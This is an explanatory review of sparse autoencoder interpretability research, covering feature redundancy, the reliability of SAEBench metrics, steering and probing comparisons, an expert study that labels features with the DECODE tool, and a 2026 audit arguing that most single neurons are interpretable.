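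This is a relative figure. Only 0.2% to 3.8% of features in the quarter had a near-duplicate, depending on the design. Redundancy is worst among the most active features. Even in Matryoshka dictionaries, which have few redundant features among the top 100, about a third of the top ten belonged to a redundant pair.

Some of these pairs may come from what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, where two features write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. Training does little to prevent this, because merging two features reduces the sparsity penalty only if they fire on the same tokens.

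Their example comes from a TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M. Feature 41902 fires on "the", while feature 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose" and the ending "'s". In a sample of text, the two features fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but fired together only 7 times. Their encoder directions have a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.74 for their decoder directions.

To test whether the two features have the same effect, the researchers wrote 20 openings such as "The committee's primary" and kept the 18 on which neither feature was active. They added each feature's direction to the model's activation, scaled to the same size, and measured the model's score for "aim" as the next word. On average, one direction raised the score by 0.56 and the other by 0.61, and the two effects varied together across the openings. Control features with unrelated directions had much less effect. However,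 the researchers chose "aim" after some exploration and tested only that word.

Sharding differs from absorption, which requires one concept to be a special case of the other. Separating "the" from possessives may not be a fault, since the distinction is real in English.

Sharding explains only part of the redundancy. Among pairs with similar directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, while 29.9% fired in nearly the same places and were closer to duplicates. When Zhang and Wang also required clearly different encoder directions, only 2.6% to 3.8% of redundant pairs qualified as sharding.

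### Does a large share mean a large effect?

Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those "contributing most to model computation". Dominance measures this only indirectly, because it adds up strengths and ignores the length of each feature's direction, which some designs allow to vary. A feature with strength 12 and a direction of length 0.25 adds a vector of length 3 to the reconstruction. A feature with strength 4 and a direction of length 1 adds a vector of length 4, although its dominance is a third as large.

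Later layers may also make little use of what a feature adds. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would alter the model's output. About 103 features were active on an average example, and the vast majority of them had no influence on the output. The paper concludes that activation alone is not a reliable guide to a feature's effect.

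*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly separates two roles. Some features fire on the same words that their directions promote, so they look easy to understand. Others reliably make the model write the promoted words when researchers force them on. This effect on output predicted successful steering much better, and features with only the first role were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant.

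Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a feature's causal role depends on how later layers use it. To test their broader claim, researchers could rank features by their measured effect on the output and compare DAME scores across that ranking. They would need to handle massive activations separately, because these distort the ranking.

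## Do benchmark scores pick the better dictionary?

Since 2025, researchers who design a new kind of dictionary have usually cited SAEBench scores as evidence that it improves on older ones. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench by combining existing tests with two of their own. They ran it on more than 200 dictionaries, and evaluating one takes about an hour on a single graphics card. They warn against adding the scores together, because the tests measure different things on different scales.

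### What the tests measure

SAEBench covers reconstruction, absorption and the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, along with five tests that researchers use to judge a dictionary's overall quality:

- Sparse probing measures how well one feature, or a few, can detect a known concept such as a profession or a language. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes the classifier more carefully.
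- In automated interpretation, GPT-4o-mini labels 1,000 random features and uses each label to predict which of 14 passages activate the feature.
- RAVEL is the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues also used, with edits such as moving Paris to Japan while keeping its language French.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers switch off a few features.
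- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the features for one concept spares similar concepts.

For SCR, researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns gender along with profession. They then set the features most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

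$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{fair}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

If the biased classifier gets 70% right, one trained on fair data gets 95%, and removing ten features raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 80%, the score is 10/25, or 0.4.

TPP uses one classifier for each of five professions. If removing the main "dentist" features lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the accuracy of the other four by an average of 2, the score is the difference, 0.10.

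The automated score is easy to overrate because 10 of its 14 passages are random text, on which a typical feature does not activate. A judge that always answers "no" would therefore score about 10/14, or 0.71.

Which dictionary design scores best can depend on the test. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed the activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK ones, but did best on sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and absorption. On the smaller Pythia-160M, they had no advantage on SCR.

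### One dictionary, five evaluations

Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench and led the study of absorption, later audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin first evaluated a single Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features five times with different seeds. Because the dictionary stayed the same, any difference between the scores came from random choices in the evaluation, such as which features to sample.

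| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

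The last column is for comparing two dictionaries that have each had one evaluation. If $s$ is the standard deviation, the smallest reliable difference at the 95% level is

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the noise in both scores. The 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

Suppose a new dictionary gets 0.850 on automated interpretation, against 0.839 for this one. The difference is 0.011, but the smallest reliable difference is $3.93 \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$. Two equally good dictionaries would differ by 0.011 or more about one time in eight, so this result doesn't show which is better. Averaging five evaluations of each would lower the threshold to about 0.006, making a difference of 0.011 reliable. Even then, it would only show that one of these two trained dictionaries scores higher than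 the other. The order might change if the researcher trained both again with new seeds.

TPP is much less reliable. With ten features removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the average score is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.010. The smallest reliable difference is therefore about 0.039, which is larger than the average score.

More data seems to help a lot. The single-feature threshold is about nine times smaller for sae-probes than for the original sparse probing. The thresholds are only a guide for other dictionaries, because the noise differed by up to a factor of two across the four Chanin tested.

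### Scores that fall as training goes on

Even a perfectly repeatable score can measure the wrong thing. As a second check, Chanin trained four quite different dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at intervals. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with either 50 or 100 features active per token. A score that measures quality should generally rise during training.

Most of the scores fell as training continued. TPP fell for all four dictionaries when 50 or more features were removed, but rose for all four when ten were removed, so its problem at the standard setting is noise rather than decline. SCR fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries even with ten features removed, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. These are large drops, given that the Gemma Scope dictionary scored only 0.174.

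I think Chanin goes too far in saying the falling scores imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. The slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens, so they compare a partly trained dictionary with a fully trained one. In a separate experiment, a dictionary with random weights scored about zero on both tests.

The decline might also be partly real. Ghosh and colleagues found that some dictionaries show more absorption when trained on more data. If longer training spreads a concept over more features, removing a fixed number of them will remove less of the concept, so SCR and TPP scores should fall. Chanin's check assumes that training improves a dictionary in every respect.

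### Can the scores separate similar dictionaries?

New designs are usually small changes to existing ones, so Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka dictionary that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. Each version had three training runs with different seeds. For each of 34 metrics, counting different settings of the same test separately, Chanin split the variation in scores into parts due to the version, the seed and the point in training.

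A metric passed if the version accounted for more than 20% of the variation, which noise alone would produce less than once in 1,000 tries. Only seven of the 34 metrics passed. Three of those measure reconstruction accuracy and one counts the features that are not dead, so these four don't measure meaning. The other three were sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and RAVEL's main score. The version accounted for 16% of the variation in automated interpretation, which Chanin calls weak evidence of a difference.

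With ten features removed, SCR and TPP each gave a different version the top score for every seed. Random scoring would produce this result for a given metric 38% of the time, so the variance figures are better evidence against the metrics.

The four versions may also be about equally good. They reconstruct activations differently, but nobody knows whether their features differ in quality, so a metric that shows no difference might be correct. Either way, someone comparing a single training run of each would probably pick a winner by luck.

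The metrics also gave different rankings. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for the four very different dictionaries, but only 0.08 for the four similar ones.

### A model with known features

To test whether a score tracks quality, Chanin needed dictionaries whose quality was already known. SynthSAEBench provides them by generating artificial activations from 16,384 planted features, 10,880 of which are arranged in trees. A child feature can fire only when its parent does, much as "short" always comes with "starts with S", and siblings never fire together. Some features fire far more often than others.

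Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 features, so it could learn at most about a quarter of the planted ones. Chanin measured true quality in two ways. One pairs learned directions with planted ones and averages their similarity, and the other measures how accurately each learned feature fires when its planted counterpart does.

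The benchmark tests then had to use planted features instead of professions. For example, a probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's score and the similarity of directions.

| Test | Setting | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one planted feature | 16 learned features | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of planted features | 16 learned features | +0.87 |
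| TPP | 10 removed | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 removed | +0.60 |
| SCR | 10 removed | +0.65 |
| SCR | 500 removed | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, but nearly every dictionary scored above 0.99 at detecting a single planted feature, which made good dictionaries hard to tell from better ones. Chanin also counted a test as passing if it tracked either measure of quality. On the single-feature tasks, scores had a correlation of −0.22 with firing accuracy.

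SCR looks acceptable with ten features removed. But when Chanin built a perfect dictionary directly from the planted features, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Any test that does this will sometimes give a higher score to a dictionary that is further from the correct one. Chanin also reports SCR correlations ranging from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data. I would give this less weight, because two of the variants had only five trained dictionaries each, and a correlation from five points can vary that much by chance.

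No setting of SCR or TPP passed every test. With 500 features removed, TPP tracks quality on artificial data, but its score falls during training on Gemma. With ten removed, its score rises during training but doesn't track quality.

Chanin couldn't run automated interpretation or RAVEL on SynthSAEBench. Automated interpretation needs text for a language model to read or label, but a planted feature is only a direction and a rule for when it fires. RAVEL needs a real model to edit. The audit shows that the automated interpretation score is fairly repeatable and tends to rise with training, but it provides no evidence about whether the score tracks a dictionary's true quality.

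### What goes missing without SCR and TPP

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, but one of the audit's smaller experiments shows a drawback to dropping them. Chanin took a good Gemma Scope dictionary and shuffled its decoder, so that every feature still fired on the same text but wrote some other feature's direction.

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
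| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

As with the frozen decoders, automated interpretation and sparse probing didn't detect the damage, because they depend only on when features fire. TPP also fell to about zero, so the two tests that Chanin rejects do detect a fault that the more reliable ones miss. Without those two tests, only RAVEL would test the directions, and SAEBench's version of it works only with Gemma 2 2B.

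In the last column, a dictionary with random weights scored 0.694 on automated interpretation, close to the 0.71 for a judge that always answers "no". The original dictionary's 0.790 is therefore only about 0.1 higher than the untrained dictionary's score.

### Do coherent features steer better?

Many people want coherent features for practical uses, for instance to steer a model by forcing a feature on while it writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries with higher interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 dictionaries, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

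They took the interpretability score from SAEBench. To measure steering, they sampled 100 features from each dictionary and steered the model with each one while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

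The correlation between the interpretability and steering rankings (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.298. If we ignore ties, the dictionary with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, in the sparsest dictionaries, which had about 50 active features per token. There was no clear correlation in the two densest groups, which had about 520 and 820.

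Measurement error probably hides some of the connection. Many of the 90 dictionaries may have interpretability scores that differ by less than 0.016, and random errors in either score pull a rank correlation towards zero. The average steering score for each of the three models was also only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, so most randomly chosen features hardly steered the model.

Wang and colleagues then tried to find the features that do steer the model. They amplified each feature, measured how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens changed, and favoured the features with the largest changes.

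| Model | No selection | Earlier selection method | New selection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The earlier method, as in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, chooses features by their effect on the output. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over it, though the improvement calculated from the averages in the table is about 30%. The comparison may slightly favor their method, because they tried several subsets of features for each dictionary and kept the one that steered best. But both methods roughly doubled the original scores, so choosing features by their effect clearly helps.

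The correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection was −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero, so a dictionary's interpretability score doesn't predict how much it will benefit from selection. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that among the features that steer best, interpretability is irrelevant or even harmful. The correlation doesn't quite support this, because it uses the percentage gain rather than the steering score after selection. For example, selection might raise a more interpretable dictionary's score from 0.20 to 0.36 and a less interpretable one's from 0.10 to 0.20. The more interpretable dictionary would still steer better, even though its gain is 80% and the other's is 100%.

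### The competition from ordinary probes

The tests so far compare dictionaries with each other, so a dictionary can score best on all of them and still be worse than a simpler tool, such as a linear probe for detecting a concept.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. It used the 113 tasks that later became sae-probes, which included recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and ungrammatical sentences. The SAE probes were classifiers that used the 16 or 128 most relevant features, mostly from Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B.

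To keep the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the result on new data. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

The researchers expected features to help most when data was poor, since a probe trained on a few meaningful features should be less likely to overfit than one trained on thousands of raw numbers. They tried very small training sets, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, and found no meaningful improvement on average in any of these cases. SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

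One of these failures involved a feature for mentions of living rooms. On English sentences, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase. The feature's label would pass most tests on English text, so finding this failure requires testing in another language.

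An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked into why. Their own SAE probes used only the last token of each text and beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. When they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, as Anthropic had, the SAE probes won on 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. Once those could also use the whole text, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%.

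In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that promising results repeatedly fooled them at first, then disappeared when they worked hard on the baseline, even though they "really wanted SAEs to win".

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. SAE probes did worse than linear probes, which they describe as very effective and needing little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs lower priority for the time being.

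Newer dictionary designs have not clearly improved probing performance. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

There are some reasonable replies. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which SAE probes using every feature and every token beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets, though the ordinary probes were restricted to a single token. They also concede that even a perfect list of the model's features might give only a mild advantage in probing. If so, losing to a linear probe is weak evidence that the features are bad.

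A probe also has to be trained on a concept that someone has chosen. In one of the 113 tasks, separating human writing from ChatGPT's, a single feature reached an AUC of 0.82. The researchers found that it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. The feature led the researchers to this problem, though they later got the same clue by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it responded most.

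## Three experts sort 16,384 features

Benchmark scores rate a whole dictionary, so they don't show which features are bad or what is wrong with them. In a November 2026 study, Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers use DECODE, a visual tool, to diagnose every feature in one dictionary. The dictionary covers layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, about three quarters of the way through the model. Neuronpedia's *GEMMA-2-9B · 31-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* page lists 16,384 features, an L0 of about 118 and an explained variance of 0.80.

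The experts needed roughly a minute per feature, so reading the whole dictionary would take one person about 270 hours, but they had only two hours. In DECODE, an expert therefore labels a small number of features, and a classifier trained on those labels extends the judgments to the rest. Automatic labelling produced more than 99% of the final diagnoses.

### What the experts saw

DECODE shows activating examples from four bands of activation strength, along with labels from three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Each label has fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. DECODE also splits the labels into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates how far the three models agree:

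$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{|E_k|-1}{2}\sum_{j \in C_k} w_j$$

$C_k$ is a group of phrases, and $|E_k|$ is the number of models that contributed to it. The weight $w_j$ is one divided by the number of phrases in that model's label, so long labels don't count for more. Suppose one model writes "missing items", another writes "absence", and the third writes "missing things; legal citations". The group about absence has phrases from all three models and contributes $1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5$. "Legal citations" comes from only one model, so it contributes nothing. The agreement score is $2.5/3$, or about 0.83. A high score doesn't prove that a label is right, because all three models can miss the same pattern.

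The expert first labels 20 or 30 typical cases, then the ones that are hardest for the classifier. Once the classifier's predictions stabilize, DECODE shows the expert cases where the classifier is confident but two classifiers of other kinds disagree with it. The expert then applies the classifier's labels to the remaining cases.

### Similar features, side by side

In the first of three stages, experts look for features that divide a concept at an arbitrary boundary. DECODE pairs features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40 and shows their examples together.

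Feature 13143 fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Feature 13256 fires only on "state", and its label, "references to 'state'", is accurate. But an expert who compared the two noticed that the first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". No sensible concept has that boundary, so the expert classed the pair as an incoherent split, apparently a case of absorption.

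The experts' final counts of split features were only 57, 18 and 42. These counts are probably too low, because when the researchers later checked the sessions against a reference set, each session had caught 23–44% of the splits in that set.

### Is the label wrong, or the feature?

In the second stage, the expert looks for a pattern in one feature's examples, compares it with the labels and checks the scores. The feature counts as well explained if the explanation fits all the examples and distinguishes them from text that doesn't activate the feature. Otherwise, it goes to the last stage. Features with an average score below a cut-off, 0.35 by default, go to the last stage without anyone reviewing them first.

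In the last stage, the expert decides whether the labeller missed a surface pattern ("missed syntax"), missed a topic or meaning ("missed context"), or had no pattern to find because the feature is noisy. Disagreement among the three models' labels counts as a further sign of noise. The expert can also decide the label was right after all.

All three experts found this stage the hardest. One said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than meanings, and wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature fired. The "noisy" category is also rather broad, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features, and features best understood by their effect on the model's output, may need their own categories.

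### The totals

The table gives each expert's final counts, with the number diagnosed by hand in parentheses.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent split | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
| Well explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Missed syntax | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Noisy | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
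| All | 16,384 (88) | 16,384 (85) | 16,384 (106) |

In the sessions, the experts classed 43–46% of the features as noisy and 45–51% as well explained. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the dictionary, so the fix is to retrain it rather than write better prompts for the labellers.

### Are 45% of the features really noisy?

Of the features they labelled by hand, the experts called only 18%, 24% and 24% noisy, so the automatic step roughly doubled the share. The hand-labelled shares don't estimate the share for the whole dictionary either, because DECODE selected which features the experts saw, and its first stage is designed to show them suspected splits. Without the splits, the hand-labelled shares rise to between 26% and 29%, still well below 43%.

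The three totals are close, but this offers limited reassurance because the experts all worked with the same examples, scores and kind of classifier. In the second stage, they also started from the same default cut-off, which the researchers set to roughly balance features that pass and features that need revision. The nearly even split between success and failure may therefore be partly a result of that default.

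The last stage may have inflated the noisy total further. The experts labelled 34, 52 and 61 features at this stage, but placed only 21, 29 and 31 of them in one of the three fault categories. Presumably they moved most of the others back to "well explained". The classifier can assign only the three faults, so it could not move features that no expert examined back to that category.

The experts judged 47%, 38% and 41% of the features they labelled in the last stage to be noisy. If the same shares held for all the features that ended up in that stage, only 21–23% of the dictionary would be noisy. This estimate isn't reliable, because DECODE also chose the features the experts labelled, but it shows how much the 43–46% figure could depend on the automatic step.

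### Checking the labels

To measure label quality, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had diagnosed by hand. One author and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 each labelled these features independently, using the evidence in the interface. The author then read the model's reasons and chose the final labels without seeing the experts' answers. This took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. The researchers say the result reflects the author's interpretation of the categories and isn't independent ground truth.

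They report macro-F1, the average of the five categories' F1 scores, so the missed-syntax category, with 16 features, and the missed-context category, with 11, each count as much as a larger category.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Score thresholds alone | 0.36 |
| One expert's whole session | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert's hand labels | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert's propagated labels | 0.23–0.29 |
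| Two experts pooled | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |

Propagated labels, which the classifier assigned, did badly. This may be partly because DECODE tends to show experts ambiguous features, which makes the reference set harder than the dictionary as a whole. The classifier could be much better on clear cases, but we can't confirm this from the reference set because it leaves out the 16,151 features that no expert diagnosed by hand.

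The pooled score of 0.62 has a similar limitation. At least one expert labeled each feature in the reference set by hand, so pooling all three experts' labels replaces every propagated label there with a hand label. The score does not cover the other 16,151 features, where pooling only combines propagated labels.

Used alone, the score thresholds labelled 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10%, while the experts identified 67–87% in their sessions. This is good evidence against certifying features by these scores alone, at least with DECODE's default cut-offs. But the thresholds correctly identified 84% of the well-explained features, compared with only 55–75% in the experts' sessions. The experts were more suspicious of features in general, which is another reason to think that their noisy totals are too high.

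### What a random sample would show

One of the experts suggested checking a random sample of the features the classifier had labelled confidently. A random sample of the whole dictionary would test the headline figure directly, and it needn't be large. If an expert read 100 random features and found 30 noisy, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 40%, which would cast doubt on a figure of 45%.

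*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used this kind of sample to compare dictionaries. A judge read ten strong examples for each of 1,000 randomly chosen features per dictionary, without knowing which method had produced the dictionary. A feature passed if one meaningful concept explained at least six examples and no surface rule accounted for the pattern. In a BatchTopK dictionary, 17.2% passed, with a 95% interval of roughly 15–20%. This isn't comparable with DECODE's 45–51%, because a feature for a fixed phrase would fail here but could be well explained in DECODE. Every sampled feature counts in the percentage, so it estimates the pass rate for the whole dictionary.

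Such figures can depend heavily on how features are selected. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers gave randomly chosen features an average of 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability. Features that the researchers had selected for their effect in two tasks averaged 62.3 for one task and 81.5 for the other.

Random sampling also doesn't require throwing away the classifier's work. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, which uses a small hand-labelled sample to correct a large set of predictions:

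$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g_i + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (Z_j - \lambda g_j)$$

For DECODE, $g$ would be 1 if the classifier classifies a feature as noisy and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ would be the expert's verdict. $U$ and $L$ are the numbers of unlabelled and hand-labelled features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the predictions. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the classifier classifies 45% of the unlabelled features as noisy. In a random sample of 100, it classifies 42 as noisy and the expert classifies 28 as noisy. The corrected estimate of the share of noisy features is $45 + (28 - 42) = 31\%$. This estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is biased, although a poor classifier won't make it much more precise than one based on the hand labels alone.

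Experts could keep concentrating on the difficult features. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) presents a method that collects labels mainly where a model is uncertain and still gives valid confidence intervals. But the method has to be part of the design from the start. DECODE takes features from the top of a ranked list, so many have no chance of selection, and reweighting the results later can't correct for that.

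### Read the examples before the label

The study's clearest practical lesson is to read the examples before the models' phrases. One expert (P2 in the paper) read the phrases first. The main phrase for feature 10361 was "missing", and P2 found few matches for that idea in the examples, so P2 marked the feature for revision. On a closer reading in the last stage, P2 saw that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to well explained. P2 reversed two more verdicts for the same reason.

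Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. P2 rejected good labels as a result, perhaps because the phrase had narrowed the search too much. The other two experts formed a hypothesis from the examples first and did not have this problem. The researchers recommend that tools enforce this order, but DECODE doesn't always do so, since its first stage displays the best-scoring label above each feature's examples.

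Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a much larger experiment. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people assign themes to quotes from community conversations, with or without a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and people adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade language models, the models appeared to perform better. DECODE's reference set may have a mild form of this problem, since the author read Claude's reasons before settling on the final labels.

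Hiding the labels altogether would deprive experts of a second opinion, which can reveal things they missed. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on identifying speakers' attributes from text, saw the model's answer only after giving their own. Their original labels were usually right but often incomplete, with recall around 0.5 for many attributes, and the model found some of the cases they had overlooked. The labels similarly helped one of DECODE's experts, who could not find a concept for feature 582. The expert borrowed the phrase "careful examination of records" from the labels, tested it against the examples and rejected it.

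### Several readers and a shared codebook

Kim and colleagues also recommend using several experts. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two people agree on two thirds of features ($p_o$) and would agree on one third by chance ($p_e$), kappa is 0.5. The three pairs of experts shared only 16, 18 and 25 hand-labelled features, so changing one answer could shift kappa noticeably. Most disagreements were about where "well explained" ends and "noisy" begins.

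The pooled score of 0.62 suggests stronger evidence for majority voting than there is. Most of the improvement came from replacing propagated labels with hand labels, which corrected 158 more labels than it spoiled. Voting was possible for only 33 features, and its net gain was 9. A second reader can still show which verdicts depend on the person judging. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two raters judged the same feature interpretations without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers, though both had co-written the paper.

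More readers won't help much if each defines the categories differently. The first expert's session ended with 70 missed-syntax features and the second's with 1,187, based on three and six hand labels respectively. One expert's session went from two hand-labeled examples of missed context to 731. The researchers propose, but did not test, a shared codebook like those used in qualitative research, with reference examples for each category and a record of how the experts settled difficult cases. One rule might be that a feature for words ending in "-ology" counts as missed syntax if the labels mention only science. Experts would agree on these rules before the classifier applies them to thousands of features, and only borderline features would go to a second reader.

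### Other ways to choose what to inspect

DECODE picks features that will help its classifier. Two other tools start from what the user wants to know.

SAEfarer, the tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, ranks features by how often a model makes a type of error the user picks on the texts where they fire. The paper's example model sorts news articles into four topics, and the user might pick science articles misclassified as business. A feature that fires on 200 articles, 30 of which have this error, scores 15%. Weak firings count as much as strong ones, and a high score doesn't show that the feature caused the error.

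Five doctoral students tried SAEfarer and generally found the rankings helpful. But some couldn't interpret certain features, or couldn't reproduce their behaviour with text of their own. They also wanted to see whole articles, because when a feature had a high error rate, a short snippet often wasn't enough to tell whether the model or the dataset's topic label was wrong.

In *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the user types a concept, such as "plant", and the tool finds the features whose labels are closest in meaning. It then plots each feature's example passages by how strongly the feature fires on them and how closely they match its label. If the feature fires strongly on a passage that matches the label poorly, the label may be incomplete. For one feature labelled as references to plants, such a passage used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature seemed to respond mainly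 to the word.

Twelve students gave every part of ConceptViz an average rating above 4 out of 5, but the questionnaire didn't test whether their interpretations were correct. The search also depends on automatic labels, so if the plant feature had been labeled "industrial sites", a user searching for plants would probably never have opened it.

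## Are single neurons any noisier? The 2026 neuron audit

Researchers began training dictionaries because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, while the median feature interval scored 12. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are coherent. He had earlier helped establish the opposite view as a co-author of a 2020 paper with a famous example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things, and of OpenAI's 2023 project to label every neuron in GPT-2.

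His post, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The blogger thezvi quotes the main estimates in *I Can See Everything*. About 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

### Counting poles instead of neurons

Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes the poles as the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. If a neuron goes strongly positive on recipes and strongly negative on tax law, it counts as one unit that responds to two unrelated topics, or as two units that respond to one topic each if the poles are counted separately.

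The distinction between a neuron and its poles hardly matters in GPT-2, whose neurons can only go slightly below zero. In Qwen3, each neuron's activity is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If every neuron has two poles and 90% of all poles pass, then both poles pass in between 80% and 90% of neurons. Some of those neurons will still have two unrelated functions.

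### Where the 1.7% comes from

News reports compare the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7% from the 2023 OpenAI project. Head Topics describes it as the share of neurons interpretable by the project's "most generous measure". GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 307,200 neurons, so 1.7% is about 5,200 of them. Only 0.3% passed a stricter standard that OpenAI also reported, a label score of at least 0.8, so the choice of measure changed the result about fivefold within one project.

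As thezvi points out, the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. But Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools. He now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
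| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Standard | The project's most generous measure | One main meaning | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed |
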